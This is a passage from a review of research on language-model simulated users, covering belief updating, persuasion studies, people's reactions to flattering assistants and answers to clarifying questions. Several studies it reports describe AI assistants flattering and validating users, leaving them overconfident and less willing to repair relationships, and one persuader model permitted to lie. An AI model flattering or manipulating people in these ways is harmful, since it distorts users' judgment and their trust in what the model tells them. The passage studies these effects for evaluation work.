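| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 | −0.04 |

Only Llama's final ratings were clearly biased in one direction, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in the first column. GPT-5 Mini had the most accurate average of the six models but the second-largest error for individuals, so it could pass a check on average opinion while being wrong about most of the people it simulated.

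People were far more likely than the models to keep their original rating, but when they changed it, they tended to change it by more. The models also chose the neutral rating too often. Pohl and colleagues suggest that a model may change its rating simply because the prompt mentions the possibility, although they did not test this. Assistant bias is another possible explanation, but it has little support here, since accuracy showed no general trend across versions of the OLMo 3 model from different stages of post-training. Some of the gap may also come from the survey, because participants had given their first rating only minutes earlier and some may have repeated it to seem consistent.

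The last column of the table is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the person and the model put the comments in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 on average if they are unrelated. All six models scored about 0. This doesn't necessarily mean that they completely failed to understand what convinces people, because the participants also disagreed with each other. A comment that one person ranked first was often last for another, so a second participant's ranking might not have predicted the first's much better than the models did.

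The models' accuracy depended almost entirely on being given the person's initial rating. When they had to guess it from the rest of the profile and then update their own guess, all six produced final ratings that differed systematically from people's. Leaving out the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. A simulator that just repeats the initial rating is a useful baseline. Its average error equals the average amount by which people changed their ratings, and a model that can't beat it has not been shown to simulate changes of mind.

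This dependence is a problem for any simulation with more than one step, because the second update starts from a belief the simulator produced. Pohl and colleagues call the likely result "simulation drift". They infer it from single updates and did not measure it in a longer simulation.

They also found that wording affected some models more than people. Half of the participants saw the opposite of each statement, for example "There should be no Universal Basic Income." People's support for a basic income fell by 0.43 points if they saw the positive version and 0.36 if they saw the negative one. When Gemini 3 Flash played them, support fell by 0.54 with the positive version and 0.05 with the negative one. A simulated organiser might likewise respond differently to "keep the fete in the field" and "don't move the fete to the hall".

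### The same average, different decisions

Frequent small shifts matter because decisions often have a threshold. Evidence about yes-or-no opinions suggests that a substantial minority of people switch sides. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), 200 people answered five policy questions in Hebrew before and after hearing from either a person or a GPT-4 chatbot. They changed 18.4% to 23.6% of their answers, with no significant difference between the two sources or between reading a paragraph and having a conversation. The study had no group that heard from neither source, so some of the changes may be the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer a question twice.

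Take an invented case. After talking to an assistant, 20% of people move 30 points on a 100-point scale and the rest do not move. Among simulated users, 60% move 10 points and the rest do not move. The average shift is

0.2 × 30 = 0.6 × 10 = 6 points

in both groups, so a comparison of averages would find a perfect match. But suppose that a user abandons a plan only after moving at least 20 points. Then 20% of people abandon it and no simulated users do. For a small decision that takes a 5-point move, such as rewording a heading, the figures are 20% and 60%. The same simulator makes the assistant look harmless where the stakes are high and too influential where they are low.

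A second conversation could produce an error in the opposite direction from the first. If the same simulated users move another 10 points, 60% of them will have reached the threshold, but the human figure will still be 20% if everyone who was going to change their mind did so the first time.

Measuring the error for each individual may not expose the problem either, because a simulator that never changes its mind can score better than a real person would. In this example, such a simulator would be wrong about people by an average of 6 points. A second person drawn at random from the same population would be wrong by an average of 9.6 points (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 30), because in 32% of pairs one person moves and the other doesn't.

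### Which arguments work

ChangeMyView, the forum that supplied Pohl and colleagues' comments, also records real changes of mind. People post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply separately.

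Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of judgments that match and p_e is the share expected to match by chance. Half of the replies had succeeded, so p_e is 0.5. The models' kappas ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so the models were right about 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The models had similar overall accuracy but made different errors. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was persuaded by about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 by about 32%. When Chen and colleagues instead asked the models to predict, as outside observers, whether the poster would be persuaded, all eight judged fewer replies persuasive. Gemini predicted success for only about 20% of the replies, but it was no better at recognising which arguments worked, with an accuracy of 53% compared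 with 54% before. Chen and colleagues link the models' readiness to concede in the first-person role to sycophancy.

Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. But replies that brought in new content did better with people, while replies that stayed close to the original post did better with models. Assertive wording made replies more persuasive to people but had no clear effect on models. The writer's credibility had more effect on models than on people. Replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility persuaded people 57% of the time and models 66% of the time. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24% of the time, but there were only about 60 of them, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

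The low kappas are partly due to noisy labels. A poster may never have read a reply that earned no delta, or may have been persuaded by it later in the thread, and a delta can mark a small concession as well as a complete reversal. The study also compares the models only with the posters, not with other readers, who might have found the outcomes hard to predict too. The result on new content is stronger evidence of a real difference, because noisy labels would weaken a pattern but would be unlikely to reverse it.

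That difference could distort a test of an assistant. If a simulated user is persuaded by arguments that restate its own position and cite the right credentials, the test will overstate how much an assistant that writes such arguments would influence people, and understate the influence of one that raises a consideration the user had overlooked.

### Following a belief turn by turn

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation can't show when a person's view changed or whether the change lasted to the end. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built PersuasionTrace, a platform where people rate their agreement from 0 to 100 after every message from an AI persuader. The persuader, GPT-5, argued against whichever side the participant leaned towards.

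In 84 four-turn conversations about whether social media is making people stupid, a clustering algorithm separated the participants into two groups. The 44 people in one group ended an average of 4 points closer to the AI's position. The 40 in the other ended an average of 44 points closer, after a large early move and a partial retreat. The average over everyone, about 23 points, hides this difference and describes neither group. The result doesn't establish that there are two types of person, because an algorithm set to find two clusters will always find two, and Moore and colleagues say that these differ mainly in the total amount of movement.

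In the same kind of conversation, repetition moved a plainly prompted simulator more than argument did. Moore and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a naive persuader that only repeated, every turn, that the proposition was true or that it was false. The naive persuader moved the simulator 7.6 points more than GPT-5 did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition took the simulator's belief from 3 to 92, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3. Among six persuaders, the naive one came second with this simulator, ahead of several of the best models available. No people faced the naive persuader, so exactly how they would have reacted is unknown, but it is hard to believe that they would have found it so convincing.

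The team's alternative keeps the belief outside the language model, in a Bayesian network. This is a set of statements, each with a probability of being true, and links that specify how one statement affects another. For instance, believing that short videos reduce attention spans might make someone more likely to think that social media are making people stupid. The 27 networks have an average of 3.45 such supporting beliefs each.

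At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into separate arguments and scores them. A program then updates the network, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. For argument *a* and belief *n*, the update begins with

f = φ_a r_{a,n} / 3  and  u = 2(p_a − 0.5)

where φ_a is the argument's rhetorical force for this simulated person, who may be susceptible to logic, emotion or authority. The relevance of the argument to the belief is r_{a,n}, from 0 to 1, and p_a, also from 0 to 1, is how far the argument supports the persuader's goal. These give a likelihood ratio:

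L = 1 + f u  if u > 0

L = 1 / (1 + f |u|)  if u < 0

If u is zero, L is 1 and nothing changes. Otherwise, the program multiplies the weight of the affected states of the network by L and rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. For a single belief with probability *p* and a persuader who wants to raise it, this works out as

p′ = pL / (pL + 1 − p)

Suppose that *p* is 0.30, *f* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.8. Then L is 1.4 and the belief rises to 0.375. The next turn starts from 0.375 even if the simulated user replied "you're absolutely right", so polite words alone can't change the belief. The rule also explains why this simulator moved 6.9 points less with the naive persuader than with GPT-5. A bare assertion contains little logic, emotion or authority, so φ_a is small, and the simulator's resistance to repetition is therefore largely built into the rule.

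*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar design in which the researcher sets how each simulated person updates their beliefs and checks whether that setting can be recovered from what the person writes. This would be useful for building a population with both stubborn and easily led users.

GPT-5.4 read the conversations and belief reports and rated their human-likeness out of 100. The Bayesian-network simulator scored 81.3, compared with 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for the plain simulator. A language model that had the network described in its prompt, but no program to update it, scored only 64.2. Explicit updating therefore seems to have made the simulator more human-like, at least as judged by a model.

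A stricter test found much smaller differences. Moore and colleagues started each simulator from the beliefs of particular participants and compared their final beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian-network simulator, 0.145 for each of the two alternatives, and 0.151 for another person with similar starting beliefs. Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result because the gaps are so small. The simulators' lower error also doesn't mean that they behaved more like people than another person would, because average error can favour a predictor that varies less than people do, as in the invented example.

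### Revising a plan

These experiments are most relevant to collaboration when an assistant argues for or against something the user wants to do. Even then, the setting differs, because few participants had anything at stake in universal basic income, whereas the organiser of the fete may have paid a deposit and told the neighbours. GPT-5 also had instructions to argue for one side and permission to lie. The closest case is a group of 106 people in Moore and colleagues' study who discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. GPT-5 shifted their ratings significantly more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did, although only nine people had the unrelated conversation. Someone who gives a higher rating to "I should leave my current job" may also still be far from resigning.

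People also revise plans for reasons other than argument. *GitHarness* (2026) distinguishes between users who supply a missing detail, users who think of a new requirement after seeing the assistant's work, and users who replace or withdraw an old requirement. Only the last group clearly involves a change of mind, which seems uncommon as the main feature of a session. In the coding logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, a language model classed the user as a "mind changer", who redirects the goal partway through, in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. Each session received only one label, so a fussy user who also dropped one requirement would not count as a mind changer. The labels also don't record whether the agent's advice caused the change.

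Simulated users change their requirements much more often, because researchers script them to. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) builds each conversation backwards from a problem with a known answer. If the original request is for a restaurant in Brooklyn, the simulated user first asks for one in New York and corrects this later. Each conversation has two such revisions, two new details and two changes of task. With these six changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that assistants keep acting on instructions the user has withdrawn. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more outdated information. By contrast, *SWE-DIVE* (2026) found no harm from simulated users who change their minds. A coding agent solved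 four of 11 tasks with such a user and three when it received the full task at once, but with so few tasks, the true effect could be sizeable in either direction.

These benchmarks test whether an assistant can adapt when a user changes their mind, but they can't show whether it talked the user into a worse plan, because the changes are fixed before the conversation begins. In Tack and colleagues' method, a model can rephrase the user's message to suit the assistant's last reply, but the content stays the same. The final version of the request is also always the correct one, so an assistant that accepted every change would never be penalised.

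The simulator that Kim and colleagues built from recorded coding sessions is more responsive, because the conditions it tracks include reasons for dropping a request, such as a new fact that made the real user switch approaches. If the new agent never uncovers that fact, the simulated user keeps to the original approach. But every condition comes from the recording, so an agent can't persuade this user with an argument the original agent never made. Simulating the organiser of the fete would require a belief about the weather that the assistant's arguments can shift, and a point at which the organiser gives up the field. Setting that point realistically would need data on how people revise their own plans, which the debate studies don't provide.

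## Accepting flattery and agreement

An assistant needs an argument to talk the organiser of the fete out of using the field, but not to praise the choice. Flattery pushes people further in a direction they already favour, so they may not notice that anything has changed. In an example from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot will probably agree with someone who asks whether films are getting longer, and also with someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

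Simulated users can show how much harm this does only if they respond to praise as people do.

### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The assistant had instructions to treat the actions of half the participants as reasonable and morally acceptable, and those of the rest as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

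In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from an internet forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read one reply, which sided with either the writer or the forum readers. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also reported how participants rated the assistant. The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic assistant's average rating was than the other assistant's, in the first imagined-conflict experiment and in the live chat.

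| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the assistant's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the assistant's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Wish to use the assistant again | +13% | +13% |

In the second imagined-conflict experiment, sycophantic replies made participants feel 43% more in the right and 21% less willing to repair the relationship. Telling them that the reply came from a person instead of an AI made no significant difference, and neither did a warmer style in the first experiment. Participants also seemed not to recognise the flattery, since they called the sycophantic assistant fair or objective about as often as the critical one.

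The effects on judgment were much smaller when the conflict was real. On seven-point scales, participants who discussed their own conflict felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make repairs, compared with 2.07 and 1.34 points for the imagined conflict. The conflicts also differed in other ways, since the forum posts were chosen because readers had condemned the writer, while the real conflicts were chosen to be ambiguous. But a simulated user's conflict is always imaginary, so even a simulator that perfectly copied people's reactions to a written scenario might overstate how much flattery changes their judgment of their own lives.

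A more serious weakness is that neither comparison included a balanced assistant. In the live chat, the assistant told one group that they had behaved well and the other that they had behaved badly, so the difference between the groups could come from praise making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did have a control condition. Its three experiments involved 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated their position on an issue such as gun control, and how certain they were of it, before the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports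 that validating chatbots left people with more extreme and more certain views than the control condition did. People who talked to them also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Chatbots that disagreed were less enjoyable and made people less willing to return, but didn't make their views less extreme. So praise seems to have an effect of its own, and criticism alone probably doesn't explain the results of Cheng and colleagues.

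Validation is also what people like about these chatbots. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that validation drove the enjoyment in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. In one three-week experiment, users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic assistant as from close friends and family, and they became less satisfied with their real social interactions.

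### When praise goes too far

Comparing two assistants can't show whether people want as much praise as possible, so *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) distinguishes five levels of validation. For example, if a user has snapped at a colleague over a missed deadline, a critical reply questions the user's behaviour, a neutral reply takes no side, and an affirmative reply politely says that the frustration is understandable. A sycophantic reply takes the user's side and praises them, and a hyper-sycophantic reply glorifies them.

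Yu and Rau had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies at each level to conflicts at work and in private life. About half of the 1,003 participants read a series of replies to the work conflicts, and the rest read replies to the personal ones. They rated each reply on a six-item sycophancy scale, with statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective", and rated how much they trusted the assistant and how competent and warm it seemed.

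Perceived sycophancy rose with each level, most sharply between affirmative and sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical reply to the neutral or affirmative one, then fell at the two sycophantic levels, especially in conflicts at work. Warmth also peaked at the affirmative level in most cases, but in conflicts in personal relationships, the most effusive replies seemed warmer again.

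Differences between the studies may explain why trust fell here, while Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the sycophantic assistant more. Cheng and colleagues compared it with an assistant that condemned the user, a kind that Yu and Rau's participants also trusted relatively little. The sycophantic replies in the first two experiments were ordinary GPT-4o messages, probably closer to affirmation than to glorification. Yu and Rau's participants also saw several replies in a row, so an effusive one would have stood out. People seem to trust quiet agreement but distrust effusive praise. A simulated user that likes both equally would overstate the appeal of effusive praise, and one that dislikes both would miss the quieter, more persuasive kind of sycophancy.

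### Four assistants and a twin for each participant

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, gave people and simulated users the same set of assistants, some more sycophantic than others. The study was mainly about personalisation. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated chatbot replies for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them, born in 52 countries, returned to compare four assistants without knowing which was which:

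- the base model, which was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it
- the pooled model, which was the base model fine-tuned on the ratings of all PRISM participants
- the personalised model, fine-tuned on the same ratings but with a short learned code for each participant
- the prompted model, a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt

Each participant completed four trials: one on a topic of their choice, one on their values, one on a controversial topic and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each trial, they sent the same opening message to all four assistants and picked the best reply. They then chatted with the four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each out of 100. The trials produced 8,473 conversations.

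People rated the personalised model 5.8 points and the pooled model 4.3 points above the base model, but they rated the prompted model 3.6 points below it. A judge model, GPT-5.4, scored the assistants' sycophancy from 1 to 10, counting excessive agreement, unearned flattery and avoidance of disagreement. The two fine-tuned models, personalised and pooled, scored 0.50 points higher than the other two, so training on people's ratings had made the assistants more sycophantic.

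People also gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, by 2.25 points for each extra point of sycophancy when length and scores on the other traits were equal. On that basis, the fine-tuned models' extra sycophancy would account for about 1.1 points of their average lead of roughly 7 points over the other two models, and their more specific answers would account for about 2.2. These are correlations, so they don't prove that sycophancy caused the higher ratings. They are compatible with Yu and Rau's inverted U, because even the most sycophantic of the four models averaged only 3.1 out of 10, so participants probably saw mild agreement and very little gushing.

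Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play a twin of each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, a description of their values, and their own account of how an AI should behave. In the first version, the twin read the person's four conversations and ranked the assistants. In the second, it received the same instruction about the topic, held its own conversations with the four assistants, and ranked them.

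### Right about the population, wrong about the person

Both versions ranked the four assistants almost exactly as people did. Kirk and colleagues estimated how strongly people and twins favoured each assistant, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 when the twins read the human conversations and 0.98 when they held their own. The first version swapped the top two assistants, which people had favoured almost equally, and the second put all four in the right order. But with only four assistants, a random order would be right one time in 24. A third version, in which the twin started from the person's actual opening message, swapped the bottom two.

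To compare individual rankings, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Four assistants form six pairs, so

tau = (C − D) / 6

where C is the number of pairs that the person and the twin put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0. As an upper limit, the researchers compared each person's ranking with the order implied by the ratings that the same person gave in the same trial.

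| | Agreement with the person's ranking (tau) | Named the person's favourite | Ranked the first-placed assistant best | Ranked the last-placed assistant best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participants themselves | 0.57 | 68.8% | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Twin reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Twin holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% | 44.9% | 7.2% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

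A tau of 0.11 means that the twin put about 56% of pairs in the same order as the person, compared with 50% by chance. Even this overstates how well the twins predicted individual preferences, because some assistants were more popular than others. The reported odds imply that people ranked the personalised model first in about a third of trials. Always naming that model would therefore match a person's favourite about as often as the twin that held its own conversations did. If the same odds hold for each pair of assistants, predicting the overall ranking for every participant would yield a tau of about 0.2, similar to the first version of the twin and better than the second. Only the twin that read the person's own conversations clearly beat these popularity-based guesses, and only at naming the favourite.

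The human upper limit is slightly unfair to the second version. People gave their ratings and rankings minutes apart, after the same conversations, while the twin judged different conversations. A person who repeated the whole experiment might also have fallen short of 0.57 agreement with their first ranking. Having some participants do each trial twice would give a fairer limit.

Part of the disagreement came from the order of the assistants. When the twin held its own conversations, it ranked the first assistant best more than six times as often as it did the last, although it was instructed to ignore the order. People slightly favoured the last position. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias mostly cancelled out in the overall ranking and only made individual rankings noisier. If a test always listed the flattering assistant first, the same bias would look like a strong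 preference for flattery.

### A narrower and more eager set of users

The twins also preferred different topics from people, favoring familiar policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only people raised events after GPT-4o's training data ended, or certain divisive subjects, including abortion, immigration to the UK and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Kirk and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model avoid starting such conversations. A test that used twins to check whether assistants pander to users' politics would then miss some of the views that assistants are most likely to pander to.

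To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues converted users' messages to lists of numbers and calculated the distance between every pair of users on the same type of topic. The distances between people hardly overlapped with those between twins. For every type of topic, there was a cut-off distance where the share of pairs below it differed by more than 90 percentage points between people and twins. The gap was widest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied more than on any other topic but the twins' remained much alike.

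GPT-5.4 also scored the users' messages from 1 to 10.

| Average score of the user's messages | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy towards the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Disclosing personal matters | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating details of the user's profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

People hardly ever flattered the assistants, and 90% of their conversations received the lowest possible score for user sycophancy. This fits the prediction in *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) that almost all sycophancy between people and AI comes from the AI, because people gain nothing by flattering a machine. The twins' eagerness also matches the excess approval that Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found in other simulated users.

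Some of the gap comes from the way Kirk and colleagues set up the twins. They prompted GPT-4o to reflect its personal traits and preferences, and gave an example of a user telling the assistant what music they like and asking for a film recommendation, which encourages both self-disclosure and friendliness. They also ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most likely words nearly every time, so some of the sameness across twins was predictable. The human participants had to keep four chats going at once, which left little time for compliments. A newer model with a better prompt might do better on all these measures. Kirk and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, and say their results describe a common but fairly simple method, not the best that simulation can achieve.

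The twins' behaviour changed the assistants' behaviour too. The same four assistants scored 0.41 points higher for sycophancy with twins than with people, nearly as large a gap as the 0.50 points between the fine-tuned models and the others. A researcher who tested one assistant with people and another with simulated users could easily mistake the effect of the different users for a difference between the assistants. This error makes an assistant look more sycophantic than it would be with people, which is the opposite of the error caused by missing pushback.

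### Turn by turn

Kirk and colleagues also measured how sycophancy develops within a conversation. GPT-5.4 scored each message from 1 to 10 after reading the conversation up to that point. It scored users and assistants in separate passes, with separate instructions for each. A user's score reflected excessive praise of the assistant, unwarranted agreement and attempts to get validation.

With people, the assistants were more sycophantic than the users throughout, and the users' scores rose only slightly. The twins' scores, by contrast, jumped as soon as the twins had a reply to respond to and then kept climbing above the assistants' scores.

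To see how each side influenced the other, the researchers took conversations with at least three user messages and fitted two equations to those with the fine-tuned models. Leaving out the adjustments for the particular model and participant, they are

U_t = a + b M_{t−1} + c U_{t−1}

M_t = a′ + b′ U_t + c′ M_{t−1}

U_t is the sycophancy of the user's message in round *t*, and M_t is the sycophancy of the assistant's reply to it. The coefficient *b* measures how the sycophancy of the user's message varies with that of the assistant's previous reply, and b′ measures how the sycophancy of the reply varies with that of the message it answers. The coefficients *c* and c′ measure how much each side's sycophancy persists from its own previous message.

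| | With people | With twins |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's last reply to user's next message (*b*) | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| User's message to assistant's reply (b′) | 0.151 | −0.084 |
| User's last message to user's next message (*c*) | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Assistant's last reply to assistant's next reply (c′) | 0.39 | 0.25 |

When a person's message scored three points higher for sycophancy, the assistant's reply tended to score 0.45 points higher. When a simulated twin's message scored three points higher, the reply tended to score 0.25 points lower. Greater sycophancy from the assistant predicted slightly more from the user, and this effect was the same size for people and twins.

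The pattern for friendliness was similar. With people, each side's attempts to build a relationship predicted more from the other (coefficients of 0.074 and 0.139). The twins' friendliness did not respond significantly to the assistant's and mostly followed from their own previous message (0.58). As the twins became friendlier, the assistants became less friendly (−0.084).

The study doesn't establish why the assistants reacted in opposite ways. One possible reason is that its definition of user sycophancy combines praising the assistant with seeking validation from it. A person who asks "I was right, wasn't I?" invites agreement, whereas a twin that thanks the assistant for its wonderful insight gives it little to agree with. If people's scores came mainly from seeking validation and twins' scores mainly from praise, the same assistant would show both patterns.

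The feedback loop between human users and the assistant is also weaker than the phrase "mutually reinforcing" suggests. If one reply is a point more sycophantic than usual, the equations predict that the next will be about 0.40 points above normal. Of that, 0.39 comes directly from the assistant's previous reply, and less than 0.01 (0.057 × 0.151) comes through the user's reaction. Each person sent each assistant only about three messages, so the conversations can't show whether small effects accumulate over weeks.

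These results all depend on one judge model, which scored both the user and the assistant. To check it, Kirk and colleagues had it score 50 conversations three times, and its scores for user sycophancy were almost identical each time. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that people would agree with its scores. If a gushing message from the user also led the judge to score the reply as more sycophantic, the scores could show a positive link where none exists. But the same judge's scores showed a negative link in the simulated conversations, so this bias alone can't explain why the two sets of conversations differ.

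### Language models as judges of flattery

Simulated users often rate the assistant they talk to, and earlier comparisons on τ-bench found their ratings too generous. For flattery, it matters more whether they can distinguish agreement that people welcome from agreement that people distrust.

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a questionnaire that makes this distinction. In three studies, 877 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. Their answers separated into three components, which are uncritical agreement (supporting the user's views without questioning them), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation). The final scale has eight items, each rated from 1 to 5.

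People reacted differently to the three components. In the second and third studies, chatbots that seemed obsequious seemed less trustworthy (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), while excited chatbots seemed more trustworthy (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement was unrelated to trust. This helps to explain Yu and Rau's inverted U, since obsequiousness may begin to outweigh the appeal of enthusiasm as praise becomes stronger.

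Rehani and colleagues then had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations, including the ones the human raters had rated. In half of the design, the chatbot had instructions to agree with and flatter the user, and in the other half to challenge the user. The table shows how many points higher the flattering chatbots scored.

| | People, second study | People, third study | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini |
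|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scale | 1.39 | 1.02 | 2.29 | 2.39 | 2.04 |
| Uncritical agreement | 1.76 | 1.19 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65 | 1.27 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| Excitement | 0.42 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 1.85 |

All three models easily separated the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones, as people did. But the models' ratings of the two groups differed by two points or more on the whole scale, while people's differed by 1.0 to 1.4. In standard deviations, the gap was 4.5 to 5.1 for the models and 2.3 and 1.6 for people. Rehani and colleagues take the models' large effects as evidence that models can do the work of human raters. That is reasonable if the task is to sort obvious cases, but the scores are not interchangeable, since a chatbot that a model scores at 4.8 might get only 4 from people.

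People and the models differed most in their ratings of excitement. People thought a chatbot could challenge the user and still be enthusiastic, and they rated the challenging chatbots 3.5 to 3.6 for excitement. The models rated them 2.3 to 3.0. The models' ratings on every item seem to reflect a single overall judgment of how sycophantic the chatbot was. People rated only a small selection of the conversations, which might explain a minor difference but is unlikely to explain one five times as large. A simulated user that can't distinguish enthusiasm from fawning would give lower ratings to a lively assistant that tells people when they are wrong.

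Yu and Rau found similar results. They had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate each reply 100 times with the six-item sycophancy scale. The models reproduced the order of the five levels, but their scores were calibrated differently from people's. Their answers to the six items were also more uniform, with an internal consistency above 0.99, compared with 0.94 for people. Yu and Rau recommend checking such ratings against people or using several models. Using several models may not be enough, since all three that Rehani and colleagues tested exaggerated the difference in excitement.

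When choosing between assistants, simulated users seem to favor sycophancy roughly as much as people do. In PRISM-X, each extra point of sycophancy raised the odds that a person would rank an assistant first by 18%, after controlling for length and other traits. Kirk and colleagues report no significant difference between people and their simulated twins, but their supplementary analysis that controls for length shows a small one. In that analysis, the increase was about 32% for twins that held their own conversations. The evidence for this difference is weak, and the assistants were not sycophantic enough to show whether a twin would ever find praise excessive.

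Yu and Rau's models rated sycophancy but not trust, so their study doesn't answer the same question either. PRISM-X also didn't measure whether flattery made the twins surer of themselves or less willing to apologise. Repeating Cheng and colleagues' experiments with simulated users would address both points. The original participants' answers would serve as the human comparison, and adding a balanced assistant and a gushing one would show whether simulated users' trust drops under the same conditions as people's.

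## Answering clarifying questions

A clarifying question asks for something a request omitted or left ambiguous. An assistant can please a user by starting on a vague request straight away, even when asking a question first would lead to a better result. For example, an assistant asked to make a seating plan for a village fete might ask how many guests will need chairs. The organiser may know the number, guess it, say they aren't sure, reply about tables instead, or realise that most people will be standing. A simulated user normally has the number in its prompt, so it answers with that.

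### What people answer

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, tested how well people cope with a long series of questions. Each participant read an Amazon product's description, which then disappeared. A search system tried to find the product by asking whether particular features were relevant to it. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "not sure", saw the 16 most likely products after each answer, and could stop at any time. The system replaced wrong answers with the right ones for 53 participants, and used the answers as given for another 48.

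| | Answers corrected | Answers used as given |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of questions answered per product | 7 | 14 |
| Correct answers | 73.1% | 78.3% |
| "Not sure" | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |

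Participants gave their reasons for stopping in a questionnaire at the end. 98% of them also called the questions easy, so people can't be relied on to notice that they are answering badly.

An answer counts as wrong here if it contradicts the product description. Some wrong answers were probably the system's fault, since participants got a few questions wrong almost every time, which suggests that those questions were ambiguous. But the participants had just read a full description of what they were supposed to want, and the researchers had excluded anyone who seemed to answer at random. Someone with only a rough idea of what they want might give more wrong answers.

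Zou and colleagues criticise earlier simulations for assuming that users will answer any number of questions and always answer correctly. Having a simulated user give wrong answers at random 15% of the time would not fully solve the problem, because real errors are concentrated among particular questions and people.

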